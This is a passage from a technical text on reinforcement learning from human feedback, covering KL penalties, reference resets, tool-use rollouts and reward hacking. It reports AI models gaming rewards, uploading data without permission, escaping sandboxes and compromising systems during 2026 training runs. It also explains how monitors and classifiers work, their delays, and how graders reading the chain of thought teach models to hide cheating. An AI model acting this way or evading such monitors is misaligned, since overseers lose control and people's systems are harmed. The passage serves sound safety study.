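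OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Such trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so they were poorly suited to revealing an error in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good.

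The case shows over-optimisation of a real product against real people's approval, which Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't include. It can't be used to judge the penalty, because OpenAI doesn't say how far the model moved from its reference or whether training penalised that movement.

### Stopping early, and better evaluators

Early stopping takes no extra work to implement, and in Gao and colleagues' runs it did as well as the penalty. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the peak in gold score isn't visible in the proxy score. A developer needs some independent measure, such as fresh human comparisons at several points in the run. Their formula suggests that stopping too soon is better than stopping too late. The model already has 85% of the maximum gain in gold score at a quarter of the peak's divergence, but only 61% at four times the peak's divergence. If the formula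 holds, these percentages are the same for all values of a and b.

Retraining the evaluator on fresh rollouts deals with the cause. If the active model has begun to exploit a mistake, its new responses contain many examples of it, and labelers can mark them down. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

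d · ( a − b · log d + b · log k )

The gain from retraining is b · d · log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single reward model gives a score of at most 1.8, and four stages over the same distance would give 4.3. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that every new reward model is as reliable on the new responses as the original was on the old ones, and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the predicted score would grow without limit. Retraining also takes new labels at every stage, and it won't correct an error that the labelers share, such as a preference for flattering answers.

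An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. If three reward models give a response 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1, taking the lowest score gives 0.1, while the outlier pulls the average up to 1.1. This works only when the models make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate long answers, and combining their scores doesn't correct a shared error. Coste and colleagues (2024) conclude that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) conclude that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Each additional model also needs memory and another pass over every response.

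The damage from a verifier's errors depends on which errors developers fix. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. At the learning rate a developer would have chosen from the verifier's scores, the first repair led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points. The verifier's own score was at least 97.3% after either repair, so developers relying on it would have missed the problem. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage they will do, and developers should look first for wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts.

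Moya and colleagues use audits to supply the missing information directly. An auditor checks a random sample of accepted responses for correctness, and the training program adds a correction that lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Before applying the correction, the program removes the part that would slow the rise in acceptance. Any probability the correction takes from hacks then goes to correct responses, as long as the steps are small and the verifier never rejects a correct answer. In the digit-replacement task, accuracy on test prompts rose from 2.2% to 97.2% when the auditor checked every accepted response, and to 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them. The audits in this experiment were always right, which is easy to arrange for digits. For a long proof or a large program, reliable audits may take far more work than running the verifier, and a type of hack that auditors never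 check gets no correction of its own.

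## Moving, resetting or removing the reference model

With a fixed reference model, the policy must diverge further to keep improving its score, and at some point the added penalty exceeds the gain. In the earlier example, the reference model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the evaluator scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, training settles at a mean score of 1.55 and a divergence of 0.68 nats. Another policy has a mean score of 2.74 but a divergence of 2.37 nats. Moving to it would add 1.19 to the score and 1.69 to the penalty, reducing the penalised objective from 0.87 to 0.37, so training does not move there even if all three scores are right.

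Whether this is a fault depends on what the penalty is for. If the reward model is reliable only on text like the reference model's, the penalty should stop training at some point. But if the evaluator is reliable everywhere and the penalty only has to keep individual updates from going wrong, a recent copy of the active model could serve as the reference without holding back progress. Developers who don't want this limit can lower β, update the reference model along with the active model, or train without a reference model.

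### What a reset does to the goal

A reference reset copies the active model's weights into the reference model. The divergence returns to zero and the penalty starts again from there. Suppose training fully solves the penalised problem before each reset. The first round multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, as before. The second round does the same to the result of the first:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

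After k rounds the factor is exp(k·r/β), which is the factor for a single round at β/k. In the example at β = 1, the rounds give these policies:

| Round | A | B | C | Mean score | Divergence from current reference | Divergence from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 0.49 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.08 | 2.89 |

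The second row is the optimum at β = 0.5 from the earlier table. With enough rounds, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response, as it would without any penalty. A penalty with regular resets therefore limits how far the policy moves in one round but not how far it moves overall.

Resets can do harm when the score is wrong. If C is really worth 0, the mean true value drops to 0.01 by the third round, because each reset replaces the reference with a model that has already begun to exploit the error.

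Resets also make the training log misleading. A developer who adds up the divergence at the end of each round gets 1.25 nats, less than half of the actual 2.89 nats between the original and final models, because the KL divergences between successive models don't sum to the divergence between the first and last. Measuring total drift requires keeping the original model.

The equivalence assumes that each round of training reaches its exact optimum. In practice, rounds end before that, so k rounds usually move the model less than the formula predicts.

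### Replacing the reference or averaging into it

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two update rules for the reference model's weights:

soft update, after every step: θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

hard update, after every τ steps: θ_ref ← θ

They applied both techniques to DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. They wanted to address a problem with DPO's gradient, which is scaled for each pair by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The margin is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. At a margin of 0, the factor is 0.5. At a margin of 4, it is 0.018, and the loss is nearly flat.

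In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and the lost probability goes to text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. A hard update returns the margin to zero and restores the gradient. In their toy problem, run with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both update rules reduced the probability of those sequences.

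With GPT-4 as judge, the updates improved the win rates of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries by 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gained 9.5, 15.1 and 2.3 points respectively on general chat benchmarks. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that, among models that had diverged equally from the original, those trained with a moving reference got better ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, so the gain doesn't come only from moving further. But GPT-4 gave these ratings too, and the experiments don't show how the updates work when the model trains on its own rollouts.

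*EMA Policy Gradient* applies the soft update, an exponential moving average (EMA), to reinforcement learning with GRPO. It recommends α = 0.01 with an update every 10 steps. With these settings, the weights in the reference model are about 1,000 steps old on average in a long run, and the initial weights still make up 61% of the reference model after 500 steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average age is at most one step.

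The difference is large because α decides how strongly the penalty slows learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives how the gap between the two sets of weights develops. Suppose that in one direction the reward alone would move the weights by g per step, and that the penalty closes a fraction c of the gap per step. This fraction is the product of the learning rate, β and the sensitivity of the model's output to that direction. If the reference model is updated at every step,

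gap_next = (1 − α − c) · gap + g

The gap settles where it no longer changes, at g/(α + c), and the active model then moves by

g − c · gap = g · α / (α + c)

per step. With a fixed reference, α is zero and the movement stops. With α and c both at 0.01, the model keeps moving at half the speed it would have without a penalty. With α = 0.5 and the same c, it moves at 98% of that speed, so the penalty has almost no effect.

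The gap stays bounded as long as c is below 2 − α. If c is between 1 − α and 2 − α, the gap overshoots and oscillates before settling. The derivation assumes that g and the sensitivity change very slowly, so it applies only to a stretch of training, not a whole run.

The clearest test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. Replacing the fixed reference with the moving average raised its mean accuracy on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 19.4% on one dataset but only from 27.4% to 27.7% on another. The paper's main reported improvement is much larger, but most of it comes from a second change, which calculates the divergence exactly over the most probable tokens.

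A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The model also solved more problems within 16 attempts, so the higher accuracy didn't reduce variety.

A moving-average reference model needs no more memory than a separate fixed one, because the program overwrites the stored weights. If the reference model was previously the active model with its adapter switched off, the moving average requires a second set of weights, but this can be a copy of the adapter, which is small.

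### Resets in long runs

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used hard resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and they trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Although β was only 0.0001, they report that the KL term could still dominate the loss later in training, and that the updates then shrank.

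The size of the loss is weak evidence for this. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the rest of the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large. Comparing the two gradients would be a better test.

Their remedy was to copy recent weights into the reference model and clear the optimiser's running averages at the same time. Those averages combine gradients from many past steps, including gradients from the old penalty. Keeping them would make the first updates after the reset still pull the active model toward the old reference model.

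Training took eight consecutive runs. When Liu and colleagues simply extended the first run, the model's score on a set of programming-contest problems dropped sharply. They reset the reference model and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and the validation scores improved again. At other times, progress stalled while the divergence suddenly rose, and a reset also helped in those cases.

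The later runs are weaker evidence about the effect of resets because Liu and colleagues also added training data, penalised responses that didn't end properly, doubled the number of responses per prompt and finally allowed longer responses. The finished model improved on the original by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. No experiment separates the effect of the resets from that of the other changes, or the effect of the new reference model from that of clearing the optimiser. ProRL, another 2025 recipe for prolonged training, also resets the reference model periodically for the same reason.

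In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which one well-timed reset was not enough to sustain improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics until its validation score peaked, then made that checkpoint the reference model and continued training with a KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but with β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 the validation score fell after a brief improvement. With β = 1 it stayed level because the model hardly learned anything more. Penalizing divergence from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate quickly. The model had learned solution patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. It had not found a flaw in the evaluator, since training and validation used the same kind of answer check.

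Their alternative, ARMOR, drops the penalty and uses the reference model as a second sampler. Each group of responses includes one correct response from the reference model. The importance ratio then compares two mixtures:

ratio = [ w · π_θ + (1 − w) · π_ref ] / [ w · π_old + (1 − w) · π_ref ]

The mixture widens the clipping limits for tokens that the reference model considers probable. Suppose the old policy gives a token a probability of 0.10, the reference model gives it 0.50, and w is 0.9. An ordinary upper limit of 1.2 stops rewarding increases once the token's probability reaches 0.12. With the mixed ratio, this happens at 0.131.

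ARMOR trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 more steps and raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 37.1% to 43.0%. Huang, Wu and colleagues chose their checkpoints by this score, so the gain may be slightly inflated. Accuracy on the 2025 problems rose from 15.2% to 18.1%.

Replacing the reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak than never replacing it. Two runs started ARMOR from different checkpoints, one at the step 140 peak and the other at step 200, after performance had dropped. Both improved, but the run from the better checkpoint ended clearly higher. It therefore seems worth checking validation scores before a reset instead of resetting on a fixed schedule. These results may not carry over to a KL penalty, though, because ARMOR's reference model contributes training examples, so a bad one does damage in a different way.

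### Why the route can matter

By the equivalence, resetting the reference k times gives training the same goal as using β/k from the start, but training may reach that goal more easily one way than the other.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify one reason, which they call coverage collapse. Coverage is the average number of responses a model has to write to get one with the highest possible score, so lower is better. A model that writes a top-scoring response a tenth of the time has a coverage of 10. They show that the average reward can rise throughout a stretch of training while top-scoring responses become extremely rare.

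Suppose, for example, that a prompt has ten poor responses, each with a probability of 0.04 and a reward of 0, an acceptable one with a probability of 0.50 and a reward of 0.9, and a best one with a probability of 0.10 and a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.55. The model has one adjustable weight per response, and the exact policy gradient for each weight is the response's probability times its advantage.

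| Response | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each poor one | 0.04 | −0.55 | −0.022 |
| Acceptable | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Best | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

The best response has the highest advantage, but the acceptable one is five times as common and its weight grows almost four times as fast. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the best response becomes less likely even though its weight is rising. After about 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has reached 0.84 and the probability of the best response has dropped to 0.03.

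Recovery is slow because the gradient for a rare response is tiny. If only the acceptable response and the best one remained, and the best had a probability of 0.02, one step would raise its log-odds by 0.0008. If the program sampled eight responses per prompt, 85% of those groups would also not contain the best response.

A weak penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this. When the best response's probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.03, its log-ratio is −1.2, which gives it a bonus of only 0.012 at β = 0.01. A much larger β would protect the response but would also keep the model from improving. With resets, β can be large because each round only has to make a small improvement. Solving one round exactly at β = 1 raises the best response's probability from 0.10 to 0.14. Every later round raises it further, because multiplying by exp(r/β) always favours the response with the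 highest score.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the collapse can be exponentially bad. For any small ε, they construct scores and a starting model that writes the best response at least a sixth of the time. Before training reaches a policy that stays within ε of the maximum reward, the probability of the best response falls to roughly exp(−1/√ε), ignoring constants, and training takes exponentially many steps. This holds with or without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

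If each round is solved exactly and the reference model is reset between rounds, the shortfall after k rounds is at most β · log(C)/k, where C is the starting model's coverage. With C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, this bound is about 0.018.

The exponential result concerns a single prompt, a table with one weight per response, and exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can cause the failure. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in language models. The guarantees for complete algorithms with resets cover models that adjust weights on top of fixed features, with scores that depend linearly on the same features. They also treat a response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens.

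The conditions are strict even there. With C = 6 and 100 rounds, the theorem for approximately solved rounds requires each round to end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its exact solution. Rounds with larger errors may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Collapse also requires some responses to score between the worst and the best. If a verifier gives only 0 or 1, the average reward on a prompt equals the probability of a best response, so the reward can't rise while that probability falls. The average over many prompts can still rise while the probability falls on some of them. The argument is therefore most relevant to reward models and to partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

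In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give a different reason why the route matters, based on mistakes in the score. They report that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the expected score, and that the reward model is more accurate there. Models trained with resets also did better at summarising Reddit posts. The β/k formula can't account for such an effect because it doesn't include the reward model's accuracy.

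The proposed explanation is that a small gradient favours flat maxima, where similar responses get similar scores. If true quality also changes only gradually between similar responses, a large jump in score between two of them must be an error, and such errors are less common at a flat maximum.

If this is right, training can target flat regions directly. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which requires computing a second gradient at slightly shifted weights. They report that this worked better than a KL penalty, whether the reward came from a reward model, rule-based scores or a judging model. In a run on grade-school mathematics with a judging model, the gradient grew just as the active model began to exploit the judge and true accuracy collapsed. Penalising the gradient prevented the collapse.

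The theory behind this assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a way to measure the distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. It also doesn't cover broad, flat errors in the reward model. If the reward model steadily prefers longer answers, for example, the reward could rise smoothly toward bad ones, and neither resets nor a smaller gradient would reveal the error.

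### Training without a reference model

DAPO omits the KL penalty on the argument that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning naturally moves far from its starting point, so the constraint is unnecessary. Long responses give a practical reason to omit it when the penalty is part of the reward, because it is summed over tokens. With a log-ratio of 0.02 per token, the total is 10 nats for a 500-token response and 200 for a 10,000-token one. At β = 0.001, the deduction rises from 0.01 to 0.20, although the model has moved no further per token. Reasoning recipes often put the penalty in the loss to avoid this.

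Removing the reference model saves its memory and its forward pass. A verifier weakens the original case for the penalty because, if its check is sound, it can check an unfamiliar response as well as a familiar one.

Liu and colleagues answer that the argument applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so it had more ability to lose. Without a penalty, the entropy of its output fell sharply early in training. A β of 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, which lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens further. They used both. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports that a small penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when training updated all the weights instead of an adapter.

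A run without a reference model has no fixed standard for total drift, and PPO's clip doesn't supply one. Reward can rise and the importance ratio can stay steady while the model's tone, factual knowledge or refusals change by any amount in ways the evaluator doesn't score. Developers can still measure drift without a penalty by keeping the original model on disk and comparing it with each saved checkpoint on a few hundred responses, which takes very little compute.

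There is little evidence that removing the reference model causes forgetting. In the ARMOR experiments, long training on mathematics with one algorithm and no KL penalty lowered a model's score on GPQA, a set of science questions, from 40.8% to 39.0%, and its score on a broad knowledge test from 43.3% to 42.2%. With DAPO as the algorithm, both scores rose. All these runs used samples from a reference model, and none had a KL penalty for comparison, so they can't show what the penalty would have preserved. A direct test would train the same model with a fixed reference model, a moving one and none, and compare the results on tasks unrelated to the training.

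Published recipes differ widely. Most of the classification in the table comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5.

| Reference model | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Fixed | InstructGPT (2022), Tülu 3 (2024) |
| Replaced during training | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), ProRL (2025), Kimi K1.5 and K2 (2025) |
| None | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, GLM-4.5, Olmo (all 2025) |

The Kimi models don't have a separate penalty. Their loss contains the reference model directly:

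loss = ( β · log[ π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ] − [ r(y) − mean score ] )²

If a response scores 0.5 above the mean and β is 1, its loss is smallest when the response is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as under the reference model. A larger β makes this change smaller. Since the reference is the latest model at the start of each round, it is also the old policy that sampled the responses. Ordinary RLHF keeps these two models separate. Here they are the same, so β limits the size of each update instead of the total drift.

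## Rollouts in which the model uses tools

In the training runs described so far, a rollout is one piece of text. When a model uses tools, it writes a command, a program outside the model carries it out, and the model continues with the result in its context. One rollout can contain hundreds of these actions, such as running code, searching or calling an online service, and the evaluator usually scores the rollout only when the task ends.

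The model still produces only tokens. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a parser searches the model's text for a set pattern, such as a pair of tags, and translates the text between the tags into an action. The environment (the outside program or system) executes the action and returns plain text. The environment also has its own state, such as the files on a disk, and the model sees only the part that the tool returns.

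### Which tokens enter the loss

Suppose the task is to repair a function so that two tests pass. The table shows one rollout, with made-up log-ratios summed over each segment.

| Segment | Source | Tokens | Log-ratio | In the loss and the divergence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Developer | 60 | | No |
| New function and a command to run the tests | Active model | 40 | 1.2 | Yes |
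| Error message | Tool | 200 | −6.0 | No |
| Corrected line and the same command | Active model | 25 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Report that both tests passed | Tool | 10 | −0.5 | No |
| Closing message | Active model | 15 | 0.3 | Yes |

The training program keeps a mask, a list with a 1 for every token that the active model sampled and a 0 for every other token, and multiplies each token's contribution by it. The reason lies in the probability of the whole rollout:

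P(rollout) = Π π_θ(model token | all text before it) · Π P(tool output | everything before it)

The weights θ appear only in the first product, so the tool's factors drop out of the policy gradient. These factors also cancel in the log-ratio, because the tool returns the same output to the same command whichever model wrote it. Masking the tool's tokens therefore introduces no error, and the divergence between the two models over whole rollouts comes only from the tokens the model writes.

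In the example, the masked log-ratio is 2.3, which gives a penalty of 0.23 at β = 0.1. Without the mask, the sum is −4.2, and the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.42. The loss also needs the mask. Without it, the tool's tokens in a successful rollout would get a positive advantage, and training would make the model more likely to write a report of passed tests itself, without running any. The importance ratio would also be meaningless for these tokens, because the sampler did not generate them.

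A program should also average the loss over only the model's tokens. If it divides the summed loss by all 290 tokens after the task description instead of the model's 80, the rollout gets 3.6 times less weight than it should, only because the error message was long.

Masked text stays in the context. Both models have to process the error message, because the probabilities of the corrected line depend on it. The reference model's forward pass therefore covers all 350 tokens to obtain 80 useful log-probabilities.

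Usually, a model gets no feedback until it has finished writing a command. Yue and colleagues add outputs to the model's last layer that count as tokens but act on the environment directly, such as the buttons of a calculator. The loss should include these actions, because the model samples them, but not the text that the environment appends. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, their method beat models limited to ordinary tokens by 26.3%.

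### One score for many steps

If a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 36% of rollouts. A failed rollout contains 1.6 wrong steps on average, but GRPO gives all 20 steps the same negative advantage. The penalty on correct steps evens out over many rollouts, because correct steps also occur in successful ones, but more steps add more noise, so training needs more rollouts.

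Yue and colleagues get finer credit by comparing two rollouts that share a beginning. They copy a rollout up to some point, force a tool call there and let the model finish. The points they choose most often are those where the model already gives a high probability to a word such as "calculate". The copy's advantage is

A = reward of the forced copy − reward of the original

The method compares the original with the copy only when every ordinary rollout in the group has failed, which leaves GRPO's own advantages at zero. If the original scores 0 and the copy scores 1, training reinforces the copy. One pair is weak evidence about one decision, though, since the rest of the copy may have gone better by luck. The reported gain also comes from the whole method, including the added actions.

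Rollout times vary more when the model uses tools, because the time spent running tools adds to the time spent generating text. If seven rollouts finish in 2 minutes and the eighth runs a test suite for 30 minutes, a loop that waits for all eight keeps its rollout slots busy only 18% of the time. An asynchronous system can update the weights while the long rollout is still running, then continue that rollout with the new weights.

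When the weights change during a rollout, its tokens come from more than one old policy. For example, the first 300 tokens may come from version 7 of the weights and the next 500 from version 8, while the trainer is already at version 9. The program therefore has to store each token's log-probability when it samples the token, since recomputing all 800 under version 8 would give the first 300 the wrong denominator in the probability ratio. The sampler also caches intermediate results for the text so far to save time, and it has to recompute them after the weights change. Otherwise, it draws the next tokens from a distribution that neither version would produce on its own.

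Starting the rollout again would avoid the mixture, but the program would have to restore the environment as well as delete the text, because the commands have already changed files or databases.

### When the environment fails

If a test server crashes or a service times out, the evaluator finds no passed tests and gives a score of 0. Suppose all four responses in a GRPO group are correct, but one server crashed. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The largest correction in the group therefore makes a correct response less likely. If the crashed rollout were left out, all the advantages would be zero, as they should be when every response is correct.

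Programs should record a failure of the environment as a separate outcome and drop that rollout from both the loss and the group's mean reward. However, it is hard to tell whether the environment or the model caused a failure. If the model's code used up the memory, dropping the rollout removes a deserved low score, so training doesn't discourage such code.

Permanent defects in a task do more harm than crashes. If a task has no honest solution but the evaluator accepts a cheat, only the rollouts that cheat get a positive advantage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments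 in training for longer.

Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model invented the results of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not go as far. The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce this behaviour, but because every environment was faulty, it is poor evidence of how much such training contributed to real incidents. Anthropic suspects that such training played some part in its own incidents.

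### Actions take effect before the score

A text-only response changes nothing until the program updates the weights. If it contains dangerous instructions, the evaluator can give it a low score, and nobody outside the training program receives it. A tool rollout, however, can delete a file at its third step and get its score only after the twentieth. A score of −100 makes later rollouts less likely to delete files but doesn't restore the deleted file.

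The penalty toward the reference model has the same limitation, since the program computes it from tokens already sampled. Suppose the reference model takes a harmful action in one of every 100,000 rollouts. An active model still identical to the reference model would take about ten such actions in a million rollouts. The score and the penalty can make these actions rarer as training goes on, but a harmful action can affect training only after it has happened.

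An evaluator that reads only the final answer may miss an action the model took with its tools. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a case from training or evaluation in which a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. The upload succeeded but the citation failed, so such an evaluator would find a missing citation and not see the upload. OpenAI said the six cases did not indicate how common such behaviour was.

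Restoring an earlier checkpoint can't reverse anything a rollout did to another system either. It only removes what the model learned after that checkpoint, as when Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training in February after finding signs of reward hacking.

Developers have to prevent harmful actions before or while they happen, by limiting what the tools can reach and checking each command. Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks a suspicious command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the classifier for training to avoid rewarding evasion. If blocked rollouts score low, training can favor harmful commands that the classifier misses as well as harmless ones. One way to avoid this is to give blocked rollouts an advantage of zero, so that the block doesn't affect the weights.

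Monitoring that only raises an alarm is slower, and it can limit how long an incident lasts but can't prevent the first action. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. An agent that issues a command every five seconds would issue 360 in half an hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since added a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is enough time for seven commands.

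### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face during internal security tests. OpenAI halted workloads in its research clusters that could run code or use internet-capable tools, and reviewed them individually before letting them resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

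On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet. It reached a public chatbot service, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October.

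The restarted runs have no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still calls this the responsible approach, because the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. A model in the middle of training is especially hard to trust because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, it may not have completed its safety training.

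The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside evaluations. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. It kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready. According to InfoCom's report of 1 December, Anthropic later delayed pretraining by six weeks, but the company said it made that decision independently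 of any security incidents.

### What the grader is allowed to see

A grader that sees the commands and their results can give a low score to an unauthorised upload even when the final answer looks fine. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and it often reveals more than the actions do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the chain of thought.

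The aim is to keep the reasoning useful to a monitor. Suppose a task has a loophole and the model produces three rollouts. A grader that reads the reasoning rejects any cheat the model describes there. The table shows the scores, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Rollout | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 (−0.71) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 (−0.71) | 1 (0.71) |
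| Cheats without writing it down | 1 (1.41) | 1 (0.71) |

If the grader sees the model's reasoning, training favours cheating without mentioning it there. When the reasoning is hidden from the grader, training reinforces cheats equally whether or not the model mentions them, and a separate monitor can still find the ones it does mention. Developers can then fix the environment, as long as they keep the monitor's findings out of the score.

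The table also shows the drawback of hiding the reasoning from the grader. This grader gives full marks to a cheat that a grader with access to the reasoning would have caught, so the model learns to cheat more until someone fixes the loophole. The drawback is small when the action itself reveals the cheating, as when a program contains the expected answers of the tests. It is larger when only the reasoning shows whether an omission was deliberate. The grader also can't reject a correct answer that the model reached by invalid steps.

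The loss still includes the reasoning tokens when they are hidden from the grader. The active model sampled those tokens, so they get the same advantage as the rest of the rollout and count towards the divergence. Training can therefore still change how the model reasons. Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct reward for reasoning that looks good to a grader.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that graders could see the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Anthropic traced its cases to several misconfigurations. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. The case for hiding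 the reasoning therefore depends more on the incentive in the table than on harm measured in these runs.

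## Coding faults and the curves that reveal them

The loss is much less useful for finding coding faults in RLHF than in supervised training, where a serious fault often shows up in it. At the first gradient step on a batch, every importance ratio is 1, so PPO's policy loss is minus the mean advantage, which whitening has just set to zero. GRPO's loss can likewise be close to zero while its gradient is large. The forum post *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* describes a run that logged a loss of zero but a nonzero reward and gradient. Correct code can produce such a log. An early version of Hugging Face's GRPO trainer made only one update per batch, so its ratios were always 1.

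Training also continues when the code is wrong. The update raises whatever number the program passes to it as the reward, so a reward read from the wrong place can rise as steadily as a correct one. Lambert considers silent mistakes, such as wrong masks and outdated stored values, harder to find than errors in the mathematics. The model may learn to exploit the fault, as happened when blocking the end-of-text token turned the penalty into a bonus.

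### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues report a fault they noticed only after the run finished. They were training a model to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy tone, using a reward model fitted to people's choices. They told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. Normally, Ziegler and colleagues note, such a flip makes a model's output incoherent, but this bug reversed the KL penalty as well. "The reward" must mean the total here, because negating the score alone would have left the penalty working. The two flips combine like this:

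intended reward: r − β · log-ratio

total negated: −r + β · log-ratio

penalty's sign flipped as well: −r − β · log-ratio

The second line rewards the model for moving away from the reference model, which leads to gibberish. The third is a normal penalised objective with −r in place of r, so its optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(−r(y)/β)

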